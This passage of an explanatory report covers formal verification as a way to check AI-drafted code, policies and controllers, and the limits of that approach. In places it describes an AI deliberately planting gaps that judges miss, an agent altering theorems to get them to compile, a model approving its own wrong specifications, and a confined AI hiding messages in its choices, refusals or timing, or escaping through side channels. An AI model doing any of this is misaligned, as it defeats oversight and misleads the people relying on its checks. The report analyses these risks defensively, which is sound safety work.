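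A translator that silently corrected false claims would defeat the purpose of the check. If an agent falsely claims that its plan never pays a refund twice, and the translator turns that claim into a true formula, the proof succeeds and the customer is still refunded twice.

Other studies compared how often a model's output passes a formal check with how often it means the right thing. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks to translate into Lean. The agent combined GPT-5.2 with search tools and access to Lean. The study accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models from different companies each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. *Reparo* (2026) tested model-written access policies in Cedar and other policy languages by comparing their decisions with expected ones. Models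 also helped produce the expected decisions, so some disagreements may be errors in the test.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for specifying programs that run on many processors or computers at once. In their benchmark, *SysMoBench*, the language model writes the description that a model checker examines, and the benchmark supplies the properties to check. The team reran the test with newer models in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*.

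| What the models wrote | Passed the formal check | Matched the intended meaning or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statements in Lean (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Access policies in Cedar (*Reparo*) | nearly all, after repair | 82.0–86.5% of decisions |
| Access policies in Rego (*Reparo*) | nearly all, after repair | 76.3–80.2% of decisions |
| Descriptions of real systems in TLA+ (SIGOPS) | nearly all | about 46% |

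The errors can be subtle. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one theorem in complex analysis has a condition about every loop in a region. The agent's version introduces the loop but never uses it, so the condition always holds. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong.

Access to Lean's error messages caused part of the problem. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With only the error messages, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The agent used the messages to make its translations compile, but some of its repairs changed the theorem.

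Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations, including Claude's own. They found translation errors in only 4 and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Still, the result suggests an older model is a poor judge of a newer one's translations.

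Specifications for programs are closer to what a gate for code needs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to specify 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust. They tested each specification on correct and incorrect answers, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its specifications passing every test. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 57.8%, often failing to specify problems it could solve. When asked for a program instead, it solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

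Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the errors with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification accepts any position where the number occurs. Another requires that the list contain no repeats. A program that verifies against the second specification may do anything when the list contains repeats, although the specification looks harmless because it is stricter.

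When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, so relying on its judgment would have missed about a quarter of these errors.

These experiments measured unintentional mistakes. A model could deliberately leave the kind of gap that judges tend to miss, so the error rates do not measure how well the same judges would detect sabotage.

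### Texts that no program can always translate

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivially true if n exists, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, n and r are undefined. A faithful translator would have to find out whether n exists, and no program can do this for all such equations, even if it could determine whether any given program finishes.

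A model's translation can hide the difficulty without solving it. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, because x₁ can be n and x₂ can be 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark. The airline could have the same problem with a rule that caps refunds at the lowest fare sold that day. On a day without sales, the cap might become zero.

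The theorem rules out a translator that is right about every text, but it allows one that declines to translate whenever it cannot establish that the things the text describes exist, much as a sound type checker rejects programs it cannot verify. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must sometimes decline. Airline policies seldom depend on unsolvable equations, so the measured error rates are a better guide to the practical risk than the theorem.

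Bastounis and colleagues also examined a famous translation of a written proof into Lean. In 2026 OpenAI published both versions of a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one step, the written proof controls the size of a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses five. At another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. Lean's check therefore does not confirm that the written argument is correct at these points.

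The theorem still holds, because Lean's kernel checked a complete proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows it to be correct. This kind of mismatch does no harm at a gate that relies only on the theorem, but it matters if people rely on the model's written explanation of why some code is safe, since Lean may have checked a different argument.

### Critics for a drafted policy

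Mondl and colleagues use a *generator-critic loop* to improve the translation. The generator, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy, and drafts rules in Cedar. A *hard critic*, a deterministic program, checks the draft's grammar, confirms that it refers only to existing tools and data, and looks for rules that contradict each other or can never apply. A *soft critic*, made up of language models, compares the meaning of the rules with the original text. The generator revises its draft in response to both.

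The hard critic can be used without trusting any model, and it could catch the airline rule that applied only to bookings in two cabins at once. But it would accept the "24 days" rule, because that rule is grammatical, refers to real data and sometimes applies. Only the soft critic could catch this error, so the airline has to trust a language model to check the meaning of its rules.

Mondl and colleagues tested the drafted rules by replaying recorded runs of agents working with medical records. On ordinary tasks, the rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. They take the high rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten guardrails did, but rules that refused every change would have blocked all 259. The two rules that fired most often were that the agent must restate the patient's identity and that it must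 get confirmation before changing a record. The recorded agents could not respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so the experiment does not show how much work an agent could do under these rules. Mondl and colleagues also did not measure how many of the rules match the sentences they came from.

GPT-5.2 wrote the first draft of the 88-rule policy. Models also translated the policy and judged the translation.

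A much larger project shows how badly such judging can fail. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had reported translating 56% of its target statements, but the user could not find a single translation without a fatal error.

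### Proving facts about the draft

A drafted policy is a formal text, so engineers can treat it as Necula and Lee treated an untrusted program, and demand a proof about it. Suppose a model drafts 300 rules for the airline's agent. A person then writes one line:

`for every booking b: draft permits cancel(b) → refundable(b) ∨ airline_cancelled(b)`

An SMT solver searches for a booking that meets neither condition but that the draft would still let the agent cancel. If the draft contains the "24 days" error, the solver returns a counterexample, such as a two-day-old ticket without insurance. If the solver proves that no such booking exists, the draft cannot permit a forbidden cancellation, regardless of who wrote the 300 rules or why. Engineers can also prove invariants about Tether's policies, which rule out forbidden sequences of actions in the same way.

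This removes the need to trust the drafting model, but only for what the line covers. A draft that refuses every customer also passes. The person could add a second line requiring the draft to permit every cancellation the airline allows, but the two lines together would specify cancellations completely, and the airline could use them as the rule and delete the model's draft. General invariants therefore save work only when people have a few firm requirements and can tolerate mistakes in the rest.

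*AutoCedar* (2026) saves more work by having a model draft the verification plan as well as the policy, but then someone has to check whether the plan is right. To test this, its developers built 200 cases by working backwards from formal specifications. An ordinary compiler turned each specification into a correct policy, and a model then wrote the English requirement.

For code, engineers can also look for gaps in a specification by damaging the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. *DafnyCert* (2026) runs the damaged versions that still verify. If one of them behaves differently from the original, the specification allows more than one behaviour. This method could reveal that the malicious refund specification allows any refund on a $313 ticket, if the tool tries that price. It would not catch a specification that requires a full refund for everyone, because that specification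 is wrong but allows only one refund for each ticket.

### Comparing the draft with the real program

If a model writes a description of an existing program, engineers can run the program and check whether its behavior matches the description. SysMoBench records real runs and splits them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. A model checker then determines whether the description allows each step.

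This exposed errors that had looked plausible. Claude Sonnet described ZooKeeper, where servers elect a leader by voting. In the real program, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude's description kept both, a pattern common in textbooks, so one server could be counted twice. Asked to describe the database Etcd, Claude instead reproduced a specification from the paper that introduced the general method Etcd uses.

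An agent can also use such comparisons to correct its own draft. *Specula* (2026) gives coding agents a debugger that helps them find the step where the description and the program first diverge. SIGOPS reports that Specula now gets full marks for conformance on every current SysMoBench task. But the team warns that the method cannot test code that never ran. In one test, the recorded runs never used one of a lock's operations, so the description of that operation went unchecked.

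Tolmach and Klaus recommend *differential fuzzing* for the same purpose. If the description can run as a program, engineers run it and the original on the same generated inputs and compare the outputs. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a rule-based translator to a language model because engineers can correct an error in a rule for every program at once. Neither kind of comparison proves that the description and the original always agree.

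Matching the real program means matching its bugs too, so a match does not show that the program does what people want. For a policy, the airline could replay last year's cancellations and look at every case where the draft and the staff disagreed. Each disagreement would be an error in the draft, an employee's mistake or a question the written policy leaves open.

### Translating the formula back into English

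People who cannot read formulas can read a translation of them. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts access rules from written policies and translates each rule back into an English sentence. A separate call to a model checks whether the original policy sentence states this rule. If the model finds a problem, a person reviews the rule along with its source.

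The evidence for this method is mixed. *claimcheck* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Lean statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Translating each statement back into English and comparing the result with the original text scored 0.65 on F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A model that compared the Lean statement directly with the original scored 0.85.

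Translating a formula back into English can hide its errors. The faulty refund rule `owed − paid = 0` translates naturally as "the airline pays exactly what it owes", which is what the airline wanted. But Lean's subtraction never goes below zero, so the rule also accepts overpayments, and the English sentence does not show this. Bastounis and colleagues object more generally that someone still has to establish that the English matches the formula, which is the original problem in reverse.

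*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step, in which a model translates the English back into a formula and a deterministic program tests whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. A mismatch means that at least one of the translations changed the meaning. The paper acknowledges that both formulas may still be wrong when they agree. In the refund example, a model could easily write the same subtraction twice.

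### What is left for a person to approve

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can ultimately determine whether a specification is correct. A program can compare a formula with a reference, but someone has to have written the reference correctly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *VerusEval* when they compared model-written specifications with reference versions. Only 42.3% of the specifications that the verifier had accepted passed all their further checks. But when they screened the 762 references and reviewed 61 suspicious ones, they found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

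Human approval isn't perfect either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of a random sample of translations. Elsewhere in the study, checks in Lean confirmed errors in two translations that most of the reviewers had considered faithful.

Omissions are particularly easy to miss because a reader sees only the rules that were written. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix reported bugs in real software and prove the fixes correct. The models' specifications were right about the functions they described but left out too many others.

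Engineers can make the decision easier by asking about a single case. Suppose two models separately draft the airline's 24-hour rule, and call the drafts A and B. A solver searches for a booking that satisfies

`A permits cancel(b) ∧ ¬(B permits cancel(b))`

It might return a case in which a customer pays for a ticket at noon, the airline confirms it at 3 p.m., and the customer asks to cancel at 2 p.m. the next day. Draft B counts the 24 hours from payment and draft A counts them from confirmation. A manager can decide which is right without reading either formula. According to *claimcheck*, a system called ARTEMIS already shows users such examples for rules about the order of events. The method cannot reveal a misreading that both drafts share.

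Whoever approves a final statement also approves the definitions it uses. Reading them all is feasible for a one-line invariant with two definitions, but much less so for 300 rules.

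## Can checking reach effects in the physical world?

The airline's gate can prevent a forbidden cancellation because a cancellation is only a change to a database. Suppose the airline also uses an AI system to drive a baggage cart, and wants the cart never to hit anyone. A gate can inspect every command the AI sends to the motor, but it cannot tell from the command alone whether the cart will hit someone, because "drive at 5 metres per second" is harmless on an empty road and dangerous on a crowded one. The gate also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions affect the world.

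### A bound that depends on a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking powerful AI systems in this way. In its design, a world model describes the effects the AI's output would have, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the output against both and produces a certificate that other people can audit. As with any other gate, nobody has to understand or trust the AI.

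The guarantee is usually a limit on a probability, because even a well-designed cart can have a brake failure. If the AI proposes a controller c for the cart and m is the world model, the verifier has to establish that

`for every probability distribution P that m allows for c: P(unacceptable outcome) ≤ δ`

The model may allow many distributions because its builders don't know everything. Suppose a trip takes the cart over ten crossings, and it approaches each one slowly enough to stop if someone steps out. A collision then requires a person in the way and a brake failure. Say the brakes fail at most once in 100,000 uses. If the airline also knew that someone steps out at one crossing in 1,000, independently of brake failures, the bound for a trip would be 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 million.

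Human behaviour is hard to predict, though, so the model can instead allow a person to step out at any crossing on any trip. The cart may then have to brake at all ten crossings, and the bound becomes 10 × 1/100,000, or one in 10,000. This is a thousand times weaker than the previous bound, but it doesn't depend on a guess about how people behave. Specialists call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it allows everything that can happen and also many things that never will.

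Both bounds hold only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, it stays right for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a trip lasts 600 seconds, and in any second there is a one-in-a-million chance that something happens that the model leaves out, such as the cart hitting a patch of oil. Adding the two risks gives

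`P(collision) ≤ 0.0001 + (1 − 0.999999^600) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0006 = 0.0007`

Most of this comes from possible errors in the model, so a better proof would hardly help. Over 1,000 trips, the guaranteed chance that the model has been right throughout falls to about 55%. This figure is pessimistic about safety, because most errors would not cause a collision, but it is one reason to certify a system for a limited time and then check it again, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

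Somebody has to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, since it does not come from the proof. An average over ordinary days is not enough if an untrusted AI designs the controller, because the AI could choose a route that takes the cart over oil every time.

### Grades of strictness

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
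|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that an AI system interprets; 3: handwritten formulas for a few limited properties; 5: parts that AI wrote and people audited | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
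| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated attacks on the system; 8: tests with a known limit on what they have not yet covered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The airline's cancellation rule is a level 3 specification, while a learned monitor that interprets a written policy works at level 2. The theorem about the refund function comes close to level 5 for world models, since it mentions only a price and a fee and makes no assumptions about the world outside the computer. Any useful theorem about the baggage cart would have to make such assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They note that a proof at level 9 is enough because people need to understand only the small program that checks it.

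Level 4 for world models is very ambitious. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof based on current physics would still be relevant after physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. That seems a sufficient answer, since a worn tyre is much more likely to cause an accident than new physics. The harder problem, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, is that connecting a model of a cart to the laws of physics takes an enormous amount of computation.

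### Machines that demand a proof

Two of the paper's co-authors had made a stronger claim the year before. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do anything provably impossible. Since checking a proof also takes little computation, people could demand a proof of safety before any powerful system acts.

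To extend this to physical machines, they propose *provable contracts*, secure hardware that checks a formal specification before it lets a device do anything. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make its DNA, and releases it from drones. Under their plan, the design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it is harmless. The chips that run AI would not run uncertified programs, and the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof of their own. Other contracts would govern how people can change these rules.

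Tegmark and Omohundro expect people to eventually deploy ordinary programs with proofs rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as such programs, while people, with AI's help, would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this arrangement to the approval of new medicines, except that hardware would enforce the rules.

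The weak point is applying theorems to physical machines. A theorem about a drone holds for a real drone only if the real drone's motors, sensors and chips behave as the theorem assumes, and no proof can establish that they do.

### What the model leaves out

Critics with engineering experience see reaching effects in the physical world as the main obstacle. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a navigation computer on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The tool covered every permitted input to the design, but not the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

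The critics also doubt that anyone can build adequate models of the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that makes a DNA sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The critics argue that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

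The data to start such a simulation are missing too. Scientists at Google have mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

Defenders reply that a model can be sound without being detailed. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model only a tiny patch of a human cell's surface and check that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter the cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a sound type checker rejects some harmless programs. It replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one. However, it would miss DNA that does harm in another way, such as a gene for a toxin.

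A more modest proposal in the same paper is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could build something close to this now by checking each order against a list. The proof would then not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, which is the same weakness the airline's rules have.

The same reasoning partly answers the objection about missing data. The cart's model needs only a distance within which there is certainly nobody, not the exact position of every worker. Sensors can often measure that distance.

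Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This argument is less convincing because an AI can correct its plan as it goes and needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

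A better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. Explicit models have helped engineers before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures has since helped bring the rate below 0.4%. The critics accept that such calculations are useful but call them estimates, not guarantees. The difference matters little for a bridge because the wind does not target errors in the engineer's model, but an untrusted AI might look for such errors.

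A further objection is that a proof about a design may not hold for a particular machine. A customer can compare a program byte by byte with the one in a theorem, but nobody can check a DNA machine this way, and it might contain a faulty part or a hidden circuit. A cryptographic signature can show which design the manufacturer certified, but the customer still has to trust that the factory built that design and that nobody has altered the machine since. Both papers propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys. This would help with later alterations, but the customer would still have to trust the factory.

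### Can anyone bound what a message does to a person?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour may be unattainable, so they suggest letting the model include every way a person might behave. This worked for the cart, where the worst a person could do was step into the road, but it works badly for an AI that talks to people. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, then every message has a possible harmful reaction, and the verifier has to reject every message. The verifier can accept a message only if the model rules out some reactions, and nobody knows which reactions a very persuasive AI could not produce.

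In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic asked its defenders how they would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The question is awkward for them because they say the method is meant for AI that may be too good at manipulation to talk to people safely, but also that it is unsuited to chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended to specify. Another critic in the discussion complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. That complaint seems fair, because a proof about a power grid can be valuable but does not address the risk from a system that millions of people consult every day.

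The defenders' alternative is to restrict what the AI can say. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple proposes giving a confined AI only problems with a single correct answer. If people ask for a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency, many designs will meet the requirements, and the AI could hide a message in its choice among them. People therefore add tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualifies. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse.

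This limits the AI to one bit of information per problem, which it conveys by answering or refusing. An AI that receives 1,000 problems could still spell out a message of up to 125 characters by choosing which ones to refuse, though that is far less than it could put into 1,000 designs. The method doesn't cover most work, which has no single correct answer. Dalrymple guesses that problems that have one account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

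### What became of the British programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved away from physical systems for now. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop methods for such guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

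Later that year, ARIA dropped its plan to pay a team to train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects could continue to their scheduled end.

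In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, now wants the programme to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes eight new cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme still lists power grids, medical devices and robots that work near people as possible later applications. One of the earlier teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

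Dalrymple still considers the original idea technically feasible. But the tools for world modelling were all theory at the time of the interview. He expected useful ones at the end of 2027, which he thinks is too late for them to be the main defence against dangerous AI. ARIA redirected the money before anyone had tried the approach at full scale, so its change of course does not show that the approach fails. However, the proposal still lacks the demonstration that its critics have asked for.

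### A simple controller behind a clever one

Engineers already give guarantees for some physical machines, and their method suits AI well. *Simplex*, a design from the 1990s, uses two controllers. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A simple one can do little more than keep the machine safe, but engineers have proved that it does so. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can put the machine in a state from which it could not recover.

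For the cart, the simple controller just brakes. Let v be the cart's speed, d the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a the rate at which the brakes slow it down. The cart needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Define

`B = v²/(2a) − d`

so that B is positive only if the cart needs more room than it has. While the cart brakes over x metres, its stopping distance shrinks by x and so does the distance to the obstacle, so B stays the same. If the cart hit the obstacle while still moving, d would be 0 and v would be more than 0, so B would be positive. The cart therefore cannot hit a stationary obstacle if B is zero or less when it starts to brake. Engineers call B a *barrier function*.

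Suppose the cart's top speed is 5 metres per second, braking slows it by 2.5 metres per second every second, and the switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.2 seconds. At top speed, the cart needs 5 metres to stop and travels up to 1 metre between checks, so the switch can leave the AI in control as long as the nearest obstacle is at least 6 metres away. If a check finds an obstacle at 5.5 metres, the simple controller takes over and stops the cart half a metre short of it. The argument covers every command the AI could send, just as the proof about the airline's gate covered every tool call.

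More complicated machines need more complicated barrier functions, which can be very hard to find. Ammann describes a solution that, like proof-carrying code, separates finding the function from checking it. Engineers train a neural network to serve as the function, and a small checker then confirms that it has the required properties. Her plan still includes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, which are certified as a whole.

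A *shield* works in a similar way but corrects one action at a time. Engineers use shields in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and some errors could be dangerous. They start with a finite model of the machine and collect all the states in which no accident has happened. They then delete every state where no action is certain to keep the machine in the collection, and repeat until no more can be deleted. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the machine in the remaining states, and replaces any other action with a permitted one.

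The repetition matters because some states make failure unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. For example, suppose a cart on a row of squares can reduce its speed by at most one square per step before each move. At speed 3, with two free squares between it and a wall, it brakes to 2 and reaches the last square safely, but on the next step it can only brake to 1 and hits the wall. The first round of deletions removes the state "speed 2, no squares left". The second removes "speed 3, two squares left", because every action from there now leads to a deleted state or straight into the wall.

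These methods work because the relevant physics is simple and the model has to be right for only a few seconds. They fail when the model's numbers are wrong. If rain halves the braking rate, the cart needs 10 metres to stop from top speed instead of 5, and the switch acts too late even though the theorem is still true. The airline could always assume wet ground, but the cart would then be slower on dry days. The formula also needs an extra term for a person walking towards the cart, since the proof assumed a stationary obstacle.

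A monitor can catch some of these errors by comparing what the cart does with what the model predicts. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so a monitor is still needed to check the model, although one critic objected that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary. A monitor would also be useful for Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was so hard to model that the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for playing against people, but its error had no proven limit. A monitor could detect when the ball stops behaving as predicted and switch to a safer controller.

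Braking is also an unusually convenient fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a moving car's controller would be unsafe, so its backup has to bring the car to a safe state while obeying a smaller set of rules that rests on weaker assumptions. Their household robot is a harder case, because it has to clean, fetch things and adapt to each person's needs while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". A shield can limit how hard the robot pushes, but it would need far more than mechanics to detect that the robot is bringing someone the wrong medicine.

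### Closing the gap or adding layers

Even a machine that handles only information is a physical object. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same parts of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no ordinary program on xv6 can corrupt the kernel's memory, but they assumed in their model of the processor that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. On a vulnerable chip, a hostile program could corrupt the kernel's memory even though the theorem would still be true of the model.

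*Side channels*, such as a computation's timing, heat or power use, are a related problem because they can carry information nobody meant to send. The confined AI that may only answer or refuse could also choose to respond after one second or two, sending an extra bit each time. Its owners can close this channel by releasing every response at a fixed time. But the computer's power use would still vary with what the AI is doing, and somebody outside might be able to measure it.

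Tegmark and Omohundro want to deal with such problems by extending the proofs down to secure hardware, which would enforce the rules as reliably as a law of nature. If this worked, people could use even a hostile superintelligence, within the limits of what they had specified. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple says he thinks people could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, after which it might escape by discovering new physics.

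Others who apply formal methods to AI security consider this too optimistic. They think a sufficiently capable AI could probably escape a verified container through a side channel. They still want to build such containers, because AI may become extremely good at writing proofs well before it becomes that dangerous. But they treat proof as one of several layers of protection, which they compare to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the others. A proof can close the gap between specification and implementation in one layer, but people still need monitoring, physical security and well-defended infrastructure for whatever gets past it.

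The evidence so far favours the second group. Proofs have extended from source code down to machine instructions, and each step has removed something from the trusted base, but the physical chip must still be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on the proof. The best practical example is HACMS, a US military research programme that put formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. According to Ammann, the software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The proofs protected the helicopter's software from hackers, but safe flight still depended on the engine, the pilots and the weather.

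## Who has to supply the domain knowledge?

The proof about the baggage cart depends on how quickly its brakes slow it down. A verifier cannot derive that rate, so somebody has to measure it, and measure it again when the brakes wear. The airline's cancellation rule also contains a number, 24 hours, but it can't be measured because the airline chose it and can change it.

Some constraints need little domain knowledge. The people who build a verifier can write "the program never crashes" once and apply it to almost any program, as the fuzz-test project did. Organisational constraints, such as refund rules and trading limits, depend on what a company or regulator has decided. Scientific constraints depend on facts about what makes an action dangerous, such as which DNA sequences help a virus infect people. A company cannot decide these facts, and sometimes nobody knows them yet.

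| Kind of constraint | Who knows the answer | Who can formalise it | How far people can reuse it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (no crashes, memory safety) | Tool builders | Specialists in languages and verifiers | Nearly every program on the same platform | Tool builders, when processors or languages change |
| Organisational (refunds, permissions, trading limits) | Managers, lawyers and compliance staff, once they have decided | An engineer or a model, if those staff check the result | Usually one organisation, or several under the same law | Whoever owns the rule, when prices, laws or customers change |
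| Scientific (dangerous DNA, drug doses, braking distances) | Researchers, if anyone | Researchers together with formal-methods specialists | Everywhere the evidence applies | Researchers and operators, when new evidence appears |

Organisations can sometimes use scientific knowledge that others have already written into rules. The AWS News Feed (2025) summarises a demonstration in which Amazon's software uses clinical guidelines to check an AI's statements about the risk that patients will return to hospital. The people who wrote the guidelines had already supplied the scientific knowledge. No such document exists for the effects of a newly designed virus.

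Even a general constraint, such as "the program must not crash", can contain an unstated decision about the domain. If a payment system finds that its records are corrupt, crashing may be better than continuing to pay people.

### What to decide before verifying a queue

Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a concurrent queue, a waiting line in a computer's memory that several parts of a program use at once. Suppose the airline keeps its refund requests in one. Booking programs add requests at one end, and payment programs take them from the other. The task seems to require no knowledge of airlines, but engineers have to answer several questions before they can prove anything:

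| Question | Why it matters for refunds |
|---|---|
| Is memory safety enough? | A queue that loses every request can still be memory-safe |
| Must each operation seem to happen at a single instant (linearizability)? | If not, two payment programs might take the same request and pay it twice |
| Must some operation always be able to finish, even if one program stalls (lock freedom)? | If not, one stalled program could hold up every refund |
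| Must requests leave in the order they arrived? | The airline may want to pay stranded passengers first |
| When does one processor core see what another has written (the memory model)? | A queue that works on one type of processor may fail on another |
| Can the computer run out of memory when a request arrives? | If so, the queue has to refuse the request, wait or drop something |
| Can a function that the queue calls use the queue itself? | It might find the queue half updated |
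| Which operations are atomic, so that no other program can see them half done? | The proof has to consider every way in which the other operations can overlap |

Some of these questions have factual answers that an engineer can look up, such as the processor's memory model. Others look technical but are business decisions. If memory runs out, dropping the oldest entry may be fine for a queue of weather updates, but for the airline it means a customer never gets her money. An engineer who doesn't know what the queue is for could prove the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus note that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered.

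Ready-made definitions can save some of this work. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the Solanalib library provides Lean definitions of accounts, instructions and common financial structures for programs on the Solana blockchain, so that each project doesn't have to invent its own. But the owner of each program still has to decide who may withdraw money from an account.

### What a trading rule leaves open

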